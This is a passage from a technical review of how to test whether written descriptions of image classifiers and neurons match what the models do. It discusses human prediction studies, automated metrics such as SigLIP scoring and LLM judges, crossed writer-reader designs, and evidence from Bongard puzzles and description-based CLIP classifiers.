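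The metric also checks only whether the network accepts the pictures that the search engine returns for a description, not whether the description fits all the pictures that the network accepts. If a cluster contains both snow leopards and snowy rocks, "a snow leopard" could get a perfect score.

The metric also uses a search engine in place of human readers. On the 70 SeLa clusters used in the human experiments, it ranks human-written descriptions above machine-written ones, as people's accuracy does, but with a much wider gap. SeLa assigned the pictures to the correct cluster 18.4% of the time with human-written descriptions and 12.6% with machine-written ones, while people chose the correct image 94.9% and 93.3% of the time. Two sets of descriptions are too few to show how well the metric tracks people's accuracy.

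For a few-shot classifier, a more direct version would give the description and the test images to a separate vision-language model and compare its labels with the classifier's. This would test the description on both images that fit the concept and images that don't. But the vision-language models that Langenfeld and colleagues tested mislabelled about a fifth of the drawings even when given the true rule, so a low score may reflect the model's own errors rather than a problem with the description.

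### SigLIP scores and human scores for the same methods

Oikarinen and colleagues show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all existing tests of neuron descriptions use a formula to compare two sets of numbers. The first set records how active the neuron is for each image, and the second records whether the description fits each image. The second set can come from people, existing labels or a model. An automated test and a human test can therefore differ only in the source of the second set, which makes them easy to compare.

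The 2025 crowd study comes close to such a comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues first scored eight methods for writing single-concept descriptions with SigLIP, the model that rates how well a text fits an image. They then had people score five of the methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. They calculated the human scores twice, once with each prior described earlier (1% for every image, or SigLIP's estimate). The table shows average correlations with the neurons' activations.

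| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP alone | People, 1% prior | People, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16: SigLIP alone | People, 1% prior | People, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.297 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.134 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
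| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

With the 1% prior, people and SigLIP rank the five methods in the same order for ViT-B-16. Two random orderings of five items would match only once in 120 times, so this agreement is unlikely to be luck. But for ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model to summarise the images that activate a neuron most, ranks fourth with SigLIP and second with people.

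That move is uncertain because Describe-and-Dissect is only 0.008 ahead of CLIP-Dissect, and each of those averages has a standard error of 0.013. Its lead over INVERT is 0.032, about twice the standard error of the difference if the two averages are treated as independent. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the order of the methods as stable and conclude that SigLIP scoring is reliable. The results support this for the best method, which comes first in every column, but less clearly for the methods in the middle.

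People's scores are lower than SigLIP's in nine of the ten comparisons. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that SigLIP's are too high, because raters' random mistakes also lower a correlation. The two sets of averages also cover different neurons, since most of the SigLIP averages for ResNet-50 include the whole layer. Even when the averages are similar, the scores for any one description may differ, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

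### Why the SigLIP prior spoils the check

With the SigLIP prior, the human scores agree more closely with SigLIP, because Describe-and-Dissect drops back to third place for ResNet-50. This agreement is not independent evidence for SigLIP, since the scores are partly based on SigLIP's own outputs.

Suppose SigLIP is almost certain that an image shows a lizard, and both raters say that it doesn't. The study caps the prior at 0.999 and assumes that raters err 13% of the time. The probability that there is a lizard is then

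0.13² × 0.999 / ( 0.13² × 0.999 + 0.87² × 0.001 ) = 0.96

SigLIP's prior has outweighed the answers of two people who agree. At the other extreme, if the prior is 0.001 and both people say yes, the resulting probability is only 0.04.

For ViT-B-16, replacing the 1% prior with the SigLIP prior raises people's scores from 0.123 to 0.186 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.094 to 0.152 for MAIA. The higher scores are almost exactly those that SigLIP gives on its own, so using them to validate SigLIP would mean comparing SigLIP partly with itself.

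Even with the 1% prior, SigLIP influenced which images raters saw and which methods people scored. If SigLIP had wrongly given a method a very low score, the human study would probably not have included that method, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

The top-ranked method, Linear Explanations, also uses SigLIP. It looks for the concept that best predicts a neuron's activations over their whole range, and the version in the table takes its concept labels from SigLIP. Under SigLIP scoring, that version gets 0.241 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.179 for a version that uses the image collection's own labels. People never scored the second version, so it is unclear how much of the difference they would confirm. Linear Explanations also comes first with the 1% prior, so SigLIP scoring doesn't fully explain its success, but it may explain the size of its lead under SigLIP.

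The same problem can occur with few-shot classifiers. If a classifier and its automated reader both use image features from the same family of models, they may confuse the same pairs of birds. Their agreement will then be high on the images that test a description most.

### Quality ratings from a language model

A popular alternative is to ask a language model to grade a description. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) did this for few-shot image classification. Four multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, labelled photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. They were given one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes. The models answered in five formats, from a bare label to axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining categories.

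Average accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the format became stricter, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. One model accounts for most of the fall, as a recalculation from their results shows:

| Required output | All four models | Without Qwen3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Label and a short explanation | 93.6% | 93.9% |
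| Label and a list of visible features | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Label and if-then rules | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| Label and description-logic axioms | 90.1% | 92.5% |

Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the three models whose size is public, dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three lost less than a point on average, and one of them did slightly better with axioms than with labels alone. Asking a model to explain itself can change its labels, so the labels that people try to predict should come from the same run that produced the description.

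Another language model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, then graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as specificity and logical coherence. To validate the grades, three researchers rated 192 of the explanations, with two rating each one. The rank correlation between the model's grades and the average human rating was above 0.60 for six of the nine qualities. It was highest, at 0.74, for whether the explanation mentioned everything important in the image, and lowest, at 0.23, for whether it counted things correctly. It was 0.38 for whether every claim could be verified in the image, which Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect, because most explanations scored close to 5 and so differed little.

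These ratings don't test whether anyone can predict the classifier's label from the explanation, because the judge and the human raters were both given the label. The human raters also saw it marked in green if it was correct and in red if it was wrong. The correlation of 0.74 therefore shows only that the judge's ratings of an explanation are similar to people's.

One rating, "local discriminativeness", was consistently higher when the classifier was right, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35 depending on the format. It is meant to measure whether the explanation names features that separate the predicted class from the alternatives. But it may partly measure whether the predicted class matches the judge's own classification, because the judge saw the photograph and could probably already recognize the classes. If it could tell that a flower was not a rose, it may have marked down any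 explanation of why it was one.

Scores also vary with the choice of judge. When a second language model graded the same explanations from the same information, its rankings correlated with the first judge's at 0.54 for local discriminativeness, 0.34 for verifiable claims and 0.17 for counting.

A small change would turn this set-up into a simulatability test. The judge and the human raters would get the explanation without the label and choose the class. If the explanation named the features that mattered, they should choose the same class as the classifier. The formats that contain general rules for each class would suit this test best, because they are less likely to give away the answer.

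### Language models that predict the classifier's outputs

In automated simulatability, a language model receives an explanation and tries to predict the classifier's output. This is the closest substitute for the human test, so it matters whether explanations help the language model as much as they help people.

When Hong and Roth had people and two language models predict another model's answers, explanations raised the language models' accuracy by about 30 and 15 points, but people's by only 2. A researcher who relied on the language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people. The gains are not fully comparable, because people saw only explanations written by GPT-4, for 50 starting questions, while the language models also worked with explanations from two other models. Hong and Roth also report how often the language models guessed, so these could evidently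 decline to answer, whereas people had to guess every time. Declining would explain why the weaker language model was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of yes-or-no question before it had an explanation, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. If explanations make a language model decline less often, its accuracy rises even if its guesses are no better.

The language models gained about as much from explanations written after the answer as from step-by-step reasoning written before it. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped produce the answer.

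Poché and colleagues looked more closely at language models in this role, which they call the simulator. They repeated and extended the experiments of *ConSim* with text classifiers. In each round, the simulator received a description of the task, with or without 20 examples of the classifier's predictions and with or without explanations. It then predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 texts.

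Simulators scored above 70% on several datasets with only the task and the class names. Adding explanations usually changed little. Concept-based explanations raised scores by about one to three points for three of the four simulators, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. When the prompt type changed, between 77% and 90% of a simulator's predictions stayed the same.

Even the content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the score. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for a dentist, and another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against one. The first list is obviously more helpful, but both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of professions that included dentists.

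Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the original task themselves and give their own answer. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even if they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is less reliable. The researchers point out that the simulators did not necessarily ignore the explanations, which may have contained little they did not already know.

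Hiding the class names behind codes such as "Class_1" stops simulators from solving the task directly, but explanations can then raise scores just by revealing which code stands for which class. The baseline mentioned earlier, which only names each class, scored within 0.002 of having no explanation when the real names were visible. When they were hidden, it beat the best of the other concept methods by an average of 0.022 and no explanation by an average of 0.138.

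### What carries over from text to images

Poché and colleagues ran their tests on text, using fairly small simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models may use explanations better, or may be even better at solving the task without them. How far the results apply to images depends on the concept.

A model used as a simulator is at least as likely as a person to classify familiar categories from prior knowledge instead of the description. In the study by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues, all four models labelled every flower photograph correctly when they gave only a label. They had a few labelled examples but may hardly have needed them. Such a model, used as a simulator, would agree with any accurate flower classifier whatever the description said. It is therefore as important with models as with people to measure agreement on the classifier's errors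 and to compare the result with that of a simulator that has no description.

A concept like "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse" has no category name that a simulator could use. The yes/no test also hides the class names by design, so a simulator given no description or examples has no information about what "yes" means and can only guess. This largely removes the first shortcut. Old Bongard problems are an exception, because the simulator may have been trained on their published solutions.

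The second problem remains whenever a description can name its category, so simulators need the same control condition as people, in which they receive only the true category name.

With images, unlike text, the simulator may also misperceive its input. It can read every word of a film review, but it may not detect which of two small shapes is further left. Such errors lower the score of a good description. Giving the simulator the true rule for some concepts measures how often it makes them, and the same check works for people.

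Using several simulators helps less than one might expect. Three of the four in the text experiments gave the same answer about 85% of the time, so their results are not independent. Poché and colleagues still recommend using several and reporting each one's results separately. They also recommend oversampling the classifier's errors and choosing tasks that are new or hard to solve from general knowledge.

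### When a good faithfulness score does not help people

Automated metrics can also fail when they measure a form of faithfulness directly. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues' human study of image classifiers, tested attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Researchers usually score these methods by changing or removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. Colin and colleagues found that such scores were a poor guide to how much the methods helped people predict a classifier's outputs. A method's usefulness also varied widely between tasks.

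A highlighted region can be exactly the one the classifier depends on without showing a person whether its colour, shape or texture matters. Sentences can name the feature, so the result may apply less to concept descriptions. Even so, a description such as "a shape with a high ratio of perimeter to area" might capture a classifier's behaviour very precisely, and a program could apply it easily, but most people could not apply it at a glance.

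### Using a metric to stretch a human test

A metric that tracks people imperfectly can still make a human test more precise. Suppose people label images for 40 concepts, while an automated reader does so for 1,000, including the same 40. If the automated scores show that the 40 happened to be easy ones, the human result can be corrected:

corrected agreement = h + β( a_all − a_40 )

Here h is people's average agreement with the classifier on the 40 concepts, a_40 is the automated reader's average on the same concepts, and a_all is its average on all 1,000. The slope β, estimated by a regression across the 40 concepts, is how much human agreement rises on average when automated agreement rises by one point. For example, if h is 75%, a_40 is 80%, a_all is 76% and β is 0.8, the corrected figure is 75 + 0.8 × (76 − 80) = 71.8%.

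The precision this adds depends on r, the correlation between human and automated scores across concepts. When many more concepts have automated scores than human scores, the margin of error is multiplied by about √(1 − r²). In the earlier example with 40 concepts and 10 images each, the margin was 7.1 points. If r is 0.7, it falls to about 5.1, which would otherwise require human scores for nearly twice as many concepts. If r is 0.3, it falls only to 6.8, so the automated scores are hardly worth collecting.

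The correlation has to be calculated across individual concepts, not across averages for a handful of methods like those in the SigLIP comparison. It also has to be calculated separately for images the classifier gets wrong, because a simulator that mostly solves the task itself could track people closely on the other images but hardly at all on these.

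## Finding out why people and the model disagree

When people use a description and label many images differently from the model, the fault may lie with the description, the model or the people. Their answers already contain some clues:

| Cause | Invented example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The description is vague or incomplete | "a shape next to another shape" | People disagree with one another, accept most hard negatives, and often say that the description doesn't settle the answer |
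| The model cannot see the property | "a spiral that turns clockwise" | The model gives nearly every image the same label, or its labels change from run to run |
| The model uses the words in its own way | "a semicircle", for any shape with a curved edge | People agree with one another and the model's labels are stable, but the two differ on a recognisable kind of image |
| People don't know the words | "a lanceolate leaf" | Specialists agree with the model much more often than other people do |
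| People make slips | any description | Disagreements are scattered over the images and shrink with a majority vote |

Some classifiers, including the one by Andreas and colleagues, always give the same image the same label, so repeating a run adds no information. Researchers can instead test these classifiers on copies of an image shifted by a few pixels.

Several causes can operate at once, and these clues only narrow the list. Varying who writes the description and who reads it is more reliable.

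### Crossing writers with readers

A bottleneck classifier writes a description and then reads it to classify images, and people can do both. Researchers can collect one description of each concept from the model and one from a person who saw the same support set. They then give each description to both the model and people, which makes four combinations of writer and reader on the same test images. When the model reads its own description, the classifier is running as it normally does.

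The table shows invented results for four classifiers. The first four columns of figures give accuracy against the true labels, because the aim is to find where errors arise. The fifth shows how often people agree with the model when both use the model's description, assuming that their errors are unrelated.

| Person writes, person reads | Person writes, model reads | Model writes, person reads | Model writes, model reads | Agreement | Likely cause |
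|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 66% | 64% | 54% | Vague description |
| 90% | 62% | 88% | 60% | 58% | Model cannot see the property |
| 90% | 68% | 64% | 86% | 60% | Model uses words in its own way |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 84% | 60% | People don't know the words |

Agreement is between 54% and 60% in every row, so on its own it would not distinguish the four cases.

A vague description lowers accuracy for both people and the model. People's accuracy falls from 90% to 66% when they use the model's description instead of a person's, and the model's accuracy falls from 86% to 64%. Both do well with the person's description, so they can recognize the property, and the problem is how the model describes it.

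If the model cannot detect the property, it scores about 60% with either description, while people do well with both, so better wording would not help the model.

A model that uses words in its own way does well with its own descriptions and badly with people's, while people have trouble with the model's. For example, the model may use "semicircle" to mean "any shape with a curved edge", both when it writes descriptions and when it reads them. It can then apply its own descriptions correctly, but a person may misread them.

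When people don't know the words, the only low score is for people reading the model's description. Careless mistakes would instead lower people's scores with both descriptions, perhaps to 74% and 72%, without affecting the model's scores.

Three averages summarise each row. In the formulas, P is a person and M is the model, and the first letter is the writer, so MP is the accuracy of people reading the model's description:

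writer effect = ½ [ (PP + PM) − (MP + MM) ]

reader effect = ½ [ (PP + MP) − (PM + MM) ]

match effect = ½ [ (PP + MM) − (PM + MP) ]

A positive writer effect means that people's descriptions work better than the model's, and a positive reader effect means that people apply descriptions better than the model does. A positive match effect means that people do better with descriptions written by people, and the model does better with its own.

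| Likely cause | Writer effect | Reader effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague description | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| Model cannot see the property | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Model uses words in its own way | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| People don't know the words | 14 | −8 | 12 |

Three of the causes produce one large effect each. Unknown words produce a mixture, because a single low score enters all three averages.

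If the four scores are independent and each has a margin of error m, each effect also has a margin of m, because ½ × √(4m²) = m. A test with 20 concepts and 10 images per concept would have a margin of about 10 points, so it could detect an effect of 22 points but not one of 8. Using the same concepts in all four combinations usually reduces the margin.

The last two causes can be difficult to tell apart. Andreas and colleagues' classifier was more accurate with true descriptions than with its own, so it can evidently interpret ordinary sentences. But when it selects among its candidate sentences, it may pick one that suits a quirk in how it interprets a particular word. People reading that description would then do badly while the model would not, just as if the people didn't know the word. Giving people a short glossary distinguishes the two causes. A definition helps people who don't know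 what "lanceolate" means, but it won't help people who already know what "semicircle" means and disagree with the model's use of it.

The comparison needs different people as writers and readers, because someone who has seen the support set can classify from memory. It also needs several writers, because one careless writer could make the model's descriptions look good by comparison. If accuracy is low in all four combinations, giving readers the true rule shows whether the concept is hard to put into words or the images are hard to classify.

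### A machine writer and a machine reader

*DESCRIBE ME AN AUKLET* (Noble and Ilinykh, 2023) had a model rather than people classify images using written descriptions. Noble and Ilinykh trained two separate networks on photographs of 200 bird species. The interpreter learned 180 species from photographs and human descriptions. For each of the other 20, it received one description and no photographs, and then had to choose among all 200 species. The describer was trained on about 47 photographs of each of those 20 species, but no descriptions of them.

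The interpreter's first choice was correct for 19.1% of photographs of the new species with human-written descriptions and 8.6% with the best machine-written ones. Guessing would be correct for 0.5%. These are averages over five sets of 20 species, and the results varied by several points between sets.

Noble and Ilinykh offer two explanations for the gap. The machine-written descriptions may lack the visual details needed to recognise a species, or they may include those details in sentences too different from the human-written ones the interpreter learned from. In the table's terms, the first is a vague description and the second is a mismatch between writer and reader.

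They looked for evidence in how far each phrase narrows down the species:

discriminativity = exp( H(species) − H(species | phrase) )

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the species before and after hearing the phrase. "Long curved bill" scores 22.9 and "short pointy bill" scores 2.9, because more species have short pointy bills. A phrase that fits a single species would score 200.

When the describer chose its words more randomly, the most informative phrase in each description scored 12.07 on average, up from 3.29, but the interpreter's accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. Noble and Ilinykh take this as a sign that the interpreter could not use the more distinctive texts. However, the formula doesn't measure whether a phrase is true of the bird being described. If the describer says a sparrow has a long curved bill, the phrase still scores 22.9, even though it would mislead a reader.

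The study had no human readers, but testing people on the same texts could show whether the interpreter or the descriptions caused the worse results with the distinctive texts. If people chose the right species more often with the distinctive texts than with the safe ones, the problem would be the interpreter, and if they also did worse with the distinctive texts, it would be the descriptions.

The order reversed on photographs of the 180 familiar species, where the interpreter classified 43.7% correctly after machine-written descriptions and 36.4% after human-written ones. Noble and Ilinykh suggest that human descriptions may leave out things people take for granted, or that the interpreter relies on accidental patterns in machine-written text. A simpler explanation may be that the descriptions covered only the 20 new species, while the interpreter always chose among all 200. If the new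 species were poorly described, it would mistake fewer familiar species for them.

### Models that state a rule and misapply it

It may seem odd that a model could describe a property it cannot see, but *Bongard in Wonderland* contains many cases of something similar. It tested eight vision-language models, all released by early 2025, on the 100 original Bongard problems in three tasks:

- **Stating the rule.** The model sees all 12 drawings and writes a rule for each side of the puzzle.
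- **Applying the rule.** The model receives the true rules for both sides, such as "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", and decides which one fits each drawing.
- **Proposing rules.** The model lists 20 possible pairs of rules, and succeeds if one of them is correct.

OpenAI's o1, the best of the eight at stating rules, solved 44 puzzles in at least two of three attempts. It proposed the correct rule for 72 puzzles. When given the true rule, it labelled all 12 drawings correctly for only 24. For 26 of the 44 solved puzzles, o1 also proposed the correct rule but mislabelled at least one drawing. It succeeded at all three tasks for 14 puzzles.

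Requiring 12 correct labels is strict, since a model that labels 95% of drawings correctly would get all 12 right only 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). Some of o1's failures were near misses. In a puzzle where one side shows the letter A, for example, it labelled 11 of the 12 drawings correctly. But for at least four puzzles that it had solved, including one about shapes whose outline pinches inward, it labelled only 6 of 12 correctly, which is what guessing would give.

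The gap doesn't seem to come from how the researchers presented or graded the puzzles. It barely changed when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given the 12 drawings as separate images instead of one combined picture. GPT-4o also judged whether a stated rule was correct, and it agreed with two human experts on 91% of 696 answers. It may therefore have wrongly credited o1 with a few puzzles, but probably not enough to explain 26.

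The researchers suggest that the models infer a likely rule from the drawings as a group without applying it to each one. The puzzles may also have been in the models' training data. Either way, a model could write a description that people apply correctly and then fail to apply it itself.

To check for memorisation, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positive and negative sides of every puzzle and repeated their test with the true rules. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 77.5% to 77.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 83.5% to 83.8%. The models were evidently not relying on memory of which side was positive, but they could still have remembered the published rules, which the swap does not change.

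Individual puzzles in *Bongard in Wonderland* illustrate different causes of disagreement. In the spiral puzzle, GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for all 12 drawings in all three runs, so it was right half the time. A model that cannot see which way a spiral turns may well give the same answer every time.

GPT-4o was also right half of the time in a puzzle where a small circle sits to the left or right of a cavity in a larger shape, as seen from inside the shape. This time it used both answers, labelling six drawings correctly and six wrongly. Its label for each drawing never changed between runs, which would be extremely unlikely if it were guessing. The researchers found that the models' answers were strongly related to whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole drawing. The models were, in effect, using a different sense of "left" from the one in the instructions, so a person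 who followed the instructions would disagree with them on exactly the drawings where the two senses differ.

The puzzle in which shapes are on the right or left of the frame shows that models can fail to write a rule they are able to apply. Eighteen of 20 people stated the rule, but no model stated it in any attempt or proposed it among 20 guesses. When given the rule, seven of the eight models labelled every drawing correctly in every run.

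People may have struggled with a puzzle about convex and concave shapes because they lacked the vocabulary. None of the 20 people stated the rule, while o1 stated it in two of three attempts and labelled all 12 drawings correctly. The researchers note that some people may not know these geometrical ideas. But the study didn't have people label drawings, so it doesn't show whether they could apply the word "convex" if a model's description used it.

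The second task used the true rule in standard wording, whereas a classifier uses a rule it wrote itself. A model that misapplies the standard rule might apply its own version more consistently, or less. To find out, researchers would have to give each model its own stated rule and have people label the same drawings with it.

### Keeping the rule and changing the reader

The accuracies that Langenfeld and colleagues report are easier to interpret as measures of reading, because they count individual drawings instead of requiring all 12 to be right. They apply only to GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), so anyone testing a 2026 model as a classifier should measure that model's reading accuracy separately.

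Their solver, which applies a rule through short programs where it can, also shows the effect of changing the reader while keeping the rule the same. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the programs, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.5% overall and from 74.4% to 81.5% on spatial puzzles. Since the description was already correct, the improvement must have come from applying it better. On puzzles about number, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 83.3%, probably because counting often requires dividing each drawing into different parts, which is hard to express in a program.

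The models also had example drawings from each puzzle, so these figures may include held-out drawings that a model labelled from the examples alone, without using the rule. A run without the rule would show how many. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, 2025) includes a task of this kind, in which one drawing is removed from each side of a puzzle and the model must return both to their correct sides without being given the rule. The rule's contribution would be the accuracy with the rule and examples minus the accuracy with the same examples alone.

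Małkiński and colleagues also have a control for models that accept any rule. The model judges whether a rule fits a puzzle, once with the puzzle's true rule and once with another puzzle's rule. A model that accepts every rule scores 100% on the true rules and 0% on the wrong ones. The same control is useful for a classifier that reads human-written descriptions.

### Checking single phrases

A description can fail because of one word, which an overall score won't identify. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) tested phrases one at a time. In its classifier, LaBo, the language model GPT-3 writes many short phrases about each category, such as "black-and-white striped fur" for a badger. CLIP then scores how well each phrase matches an image, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the category. The training images help select the phrases and set the weights,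 so predictions depend on those images as well as on what the phrases say.

The human test measures what Yang and colleagues call groundability:

groundability = images that people select as fitting the phrase / 10 images that CLIP ranks highest for it

The phrase "usually round" does not truthfully describe what CLIP computes if CLIP gives both circles and stripes high scores for it. For each of 11 image collections, workers on Mechanical Turk judged 100 phrases that carried a lot of weight in the classifier, with three workers per phrase.

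On average, people selected 14.1% of the images. LaBo's average accuracy on the same collections was 85.7% when trained on all the data, as it was for the human test. The classifier was therefore accurate even though people rejected most of the images ranked highest for its phrases. In the writer-by-reader table, this would look like a model that either associates words with different things than people do or cannot detect what the words name.

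The annotators also flagged phrases that were unusable for other reasons, marking 4.8% as not visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing unknown words. The last figure directly measures missing vocabulary. Together the three groups make up at most 23% of the phrases. Even if people rejected every image for those phrases, the average for the rest would be only about 18%. Some of the scores are low because two of the collections contain very small images that were hard to judge.

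More specific phrases seem to make the problem worse. LaBo normally selects phrases that are varied and set a category apart from the others. When Yang and colleagues selected phrases at random instead, groundability rose from 14.1% to 22.5%. They suggest that CLIP is worse at matching specific phrases to images. This is a difficulty for concept descriptions, which have to be specific to exclude hard negatives.

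A high score would be less informative than a low one because, as with neurons, looking only at the top-ranked images favours phrases that are too broad. Adding images that CLIP ranks low for the phrase would show whether people think it fits those too.

The same check can locate a fault within a concept description. For "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle", researchers could have the model and people label images for "a red shape", "a semicircle" and "to the right of" separately. If they agree on colour and position but the model also accepts ellipses as semicircles, the disagreement is over the word "semicircle". This works only if the model can read short phrases. A model trained only on full captions might fail on "a semicircle" because the format is unfamiliar, so it is safer to use complete sentences that differ in a single property.

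## What agreement shows about causes, and how to test the rest

People can agree with a classifier even if its description had no part in producing the labels. In a true language bottleneck, the design rules this out. The ShapeWorld classifier built by Andreas and colleagues computes every label as f(x; w), from the image x and the description w. If S is the support set and y is the label, then

P(y | x, w, S) = P(y | x, w)

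In words, once the image and the description are fixed, replacing the support set cannot change the label.

This guarantee requires the weights of f to stay fixed while the classifier learns a new concept. In another experiment by Andreas and colleagues, an agent searches maps for treasure buried at a constant distance from some landmark. It samples 100 descriptions of where the treasure might be, tries each one about ten times, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. The researchers then fine-tune the network on the new task, which raises the reward further. A person who had only the description could not anticipate this improvement, because it comes from changes to the weights.

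Even with fixed weights, the guarantee covers only the route the information takes, and f may still use words differently from people. If someone swapped "red" and "blue" in every training caption, the classifier would be just as accurate, because it has no other source for what the words mean. The bottleneck would be intact, but the classifier would describe red shapes as blue, and people using its descriptions would disagree with it wherever colour mattered. A human test would quickly show this disagreement, but it could not show whether the support set had a second route to the labels, so it is evidence only about shared meaning.

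A bottleneck also leaves a narrow side channel through the choice of wording. "A white ellipse is to the left of a green cross" means the same as "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse", but f may give them different probabilities on the same image. When the classifier picks whichever wording fits the support images better, its choice carries information that a person would not notice. The effect is probably small here, because the writing network learned only to reproduce true captions. Training a system end to end to predict labels through a sentence would do more to encourage hidden information in the wording.

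### Agreement without causation

Suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches by comparing new photographs with the support photographs, and is right 95% of the time. A separate captioning model looks at the support photographs and writes "a small yellow bird with black wings". People use this sentence to label the same test photographs and are right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the two agree on

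0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 91.4%

of the photographs. If someone now replaces the sentence with "a red fire engine", people will reject every bird, but the classifier's labels will stay exactly as they were, because the classifier never receives the sentence.

The agreement arises because people and the classifier can both recognise the same bird. Measuring the gain over people who see no description doesn't show whether the description influenced the labels. If those people could only guess, a description with no influence on the labels would still produce a gain of about 41 points. The captions that Laina and colleagues tested on image clusters likewise had no influence on the clusters, since the clustering networks never received them.

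Agreement on the classifier's errors is stronger evidence that a description fits the classifier, but it doesn't establish causation either. A captioning model trained on the classifier's mistakes could learn to write "a small yellow bird, including canaries". People using that description would repeat many of the mistakes, but deleting it still wouldn't change the classifier's output.

### Causation without shared meaning

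The opposite failure occurs when the text does affect the labels, but for reasons unrelated to what it means. The best evidence comes from classifiers that compare photographs with lists of phrases. Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 list visible features of each category, such as "long, thin beak" for a hummingbird. CLIP scores how well an image matches each phrase, and the category with the highest average score wins:

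score of category c = average over its phrases d of s(image, "c, which has d")

Menon and Vondrick present this as a way to see which features a classifier uses, and say it gives the classifier some inherent explainability.

However, the category name appears in every phrase and may affect the scores more than the feature does. In one example from their online demonstration, the winning category is "breakfast burrito". Its seven phrases, from "eggs" to "cheese", all score between 30.7 and 32.2, while no phrase for the other three categories shown scores above 28.7. We would expect this pattern if the name mattered more, but a single image isn't enough to show that it does.

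In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the idea by replacing the features with nonsense. They kept the category name and gave each category 30 random additions, half words and half strings of characters, so a prompt might describe a waffle "which has foot loud". They ran the classifier on eight image collections, with seven random draws. The table shows average accuracy with one version of CLIP, including results for several other ways of disturbing the phrases.

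| Text added to the category name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's phrases for the category | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| One random selection of GPT-3's phrases, used for every category | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's phrases with their words scrambled | 57.55% |
| GPT-3's phrases for a different category | 55.03% |

Random text improved accuracy as much as real descriptions did. With two other versions of CLIP, it did slightly worse (68.95% against 69.14%, and 54.20% against 54.77%). Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging over many variations of the prompt, which gives a steadier estimate of what the category looks like. In line with this, when they used only each category's best-matching phrase instead of the average, accuracy over eleven collections fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, below the 55.01% CLIP reached with category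 names alone.

The same experiments also offer some support for the descriptions. Giving each category another category's phrases lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, which wouldn't happen if CLIP ignored what the phrases mean. The real phrases also changed more of CLIP's labels than random text did, so CLIP can behave differently with the two even when its accuracy is the same. On five of the eight collections, Roth and colleagues could also add a broad term, such as "food", to the prompt. Adding GPT-3's phrases to random text and these terms raised average accuracy over the eight from 59.47% to 60.21%. But on three further collections, the same addition lowered accuracy slightly, from 51.78% to 51.67%.

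The effect of using the wrong phrases also varied greatly. Accuracy on satellite images dropped from 43.29% to 33.63%, while accuracy on birds was 52.47% with the right phrases and 52.52% with those of other species. It would therefore be a mistake to read a bird species' list as an account of how the classifier recognised it, because another species' list worked equally well. Broad terms also had mixed effects. "Land use" raised accuracy on satellite images from 40.78% to 48.86%, which suggests that its meaning helped, but CLIP did no better on birds with "bird" than with "food".

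This result suggests that a human test can miss whether a description is informative when the prompt also names the class. People who read "a hummingbird, which has a long, thin beak" would agree with the classifier on most photographs, and so would people who read "a hummingbird, which has foot loud", because both groups would go by the name. The result does not show that random words can identify an object by themselves, since every prompt included the name. The classifier was also not a few-shot bottleneck.

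The experiment also suggests testing bottleneck classifiers by replacing their descriptions with random words. The descriptions contain no fixed category name, so accuracy should fall to chance, which is 50% in ShapeWorld. If accuracy stays higher, the classifier is getting information about the concept from somewhere else.

### Examples left beside the rule

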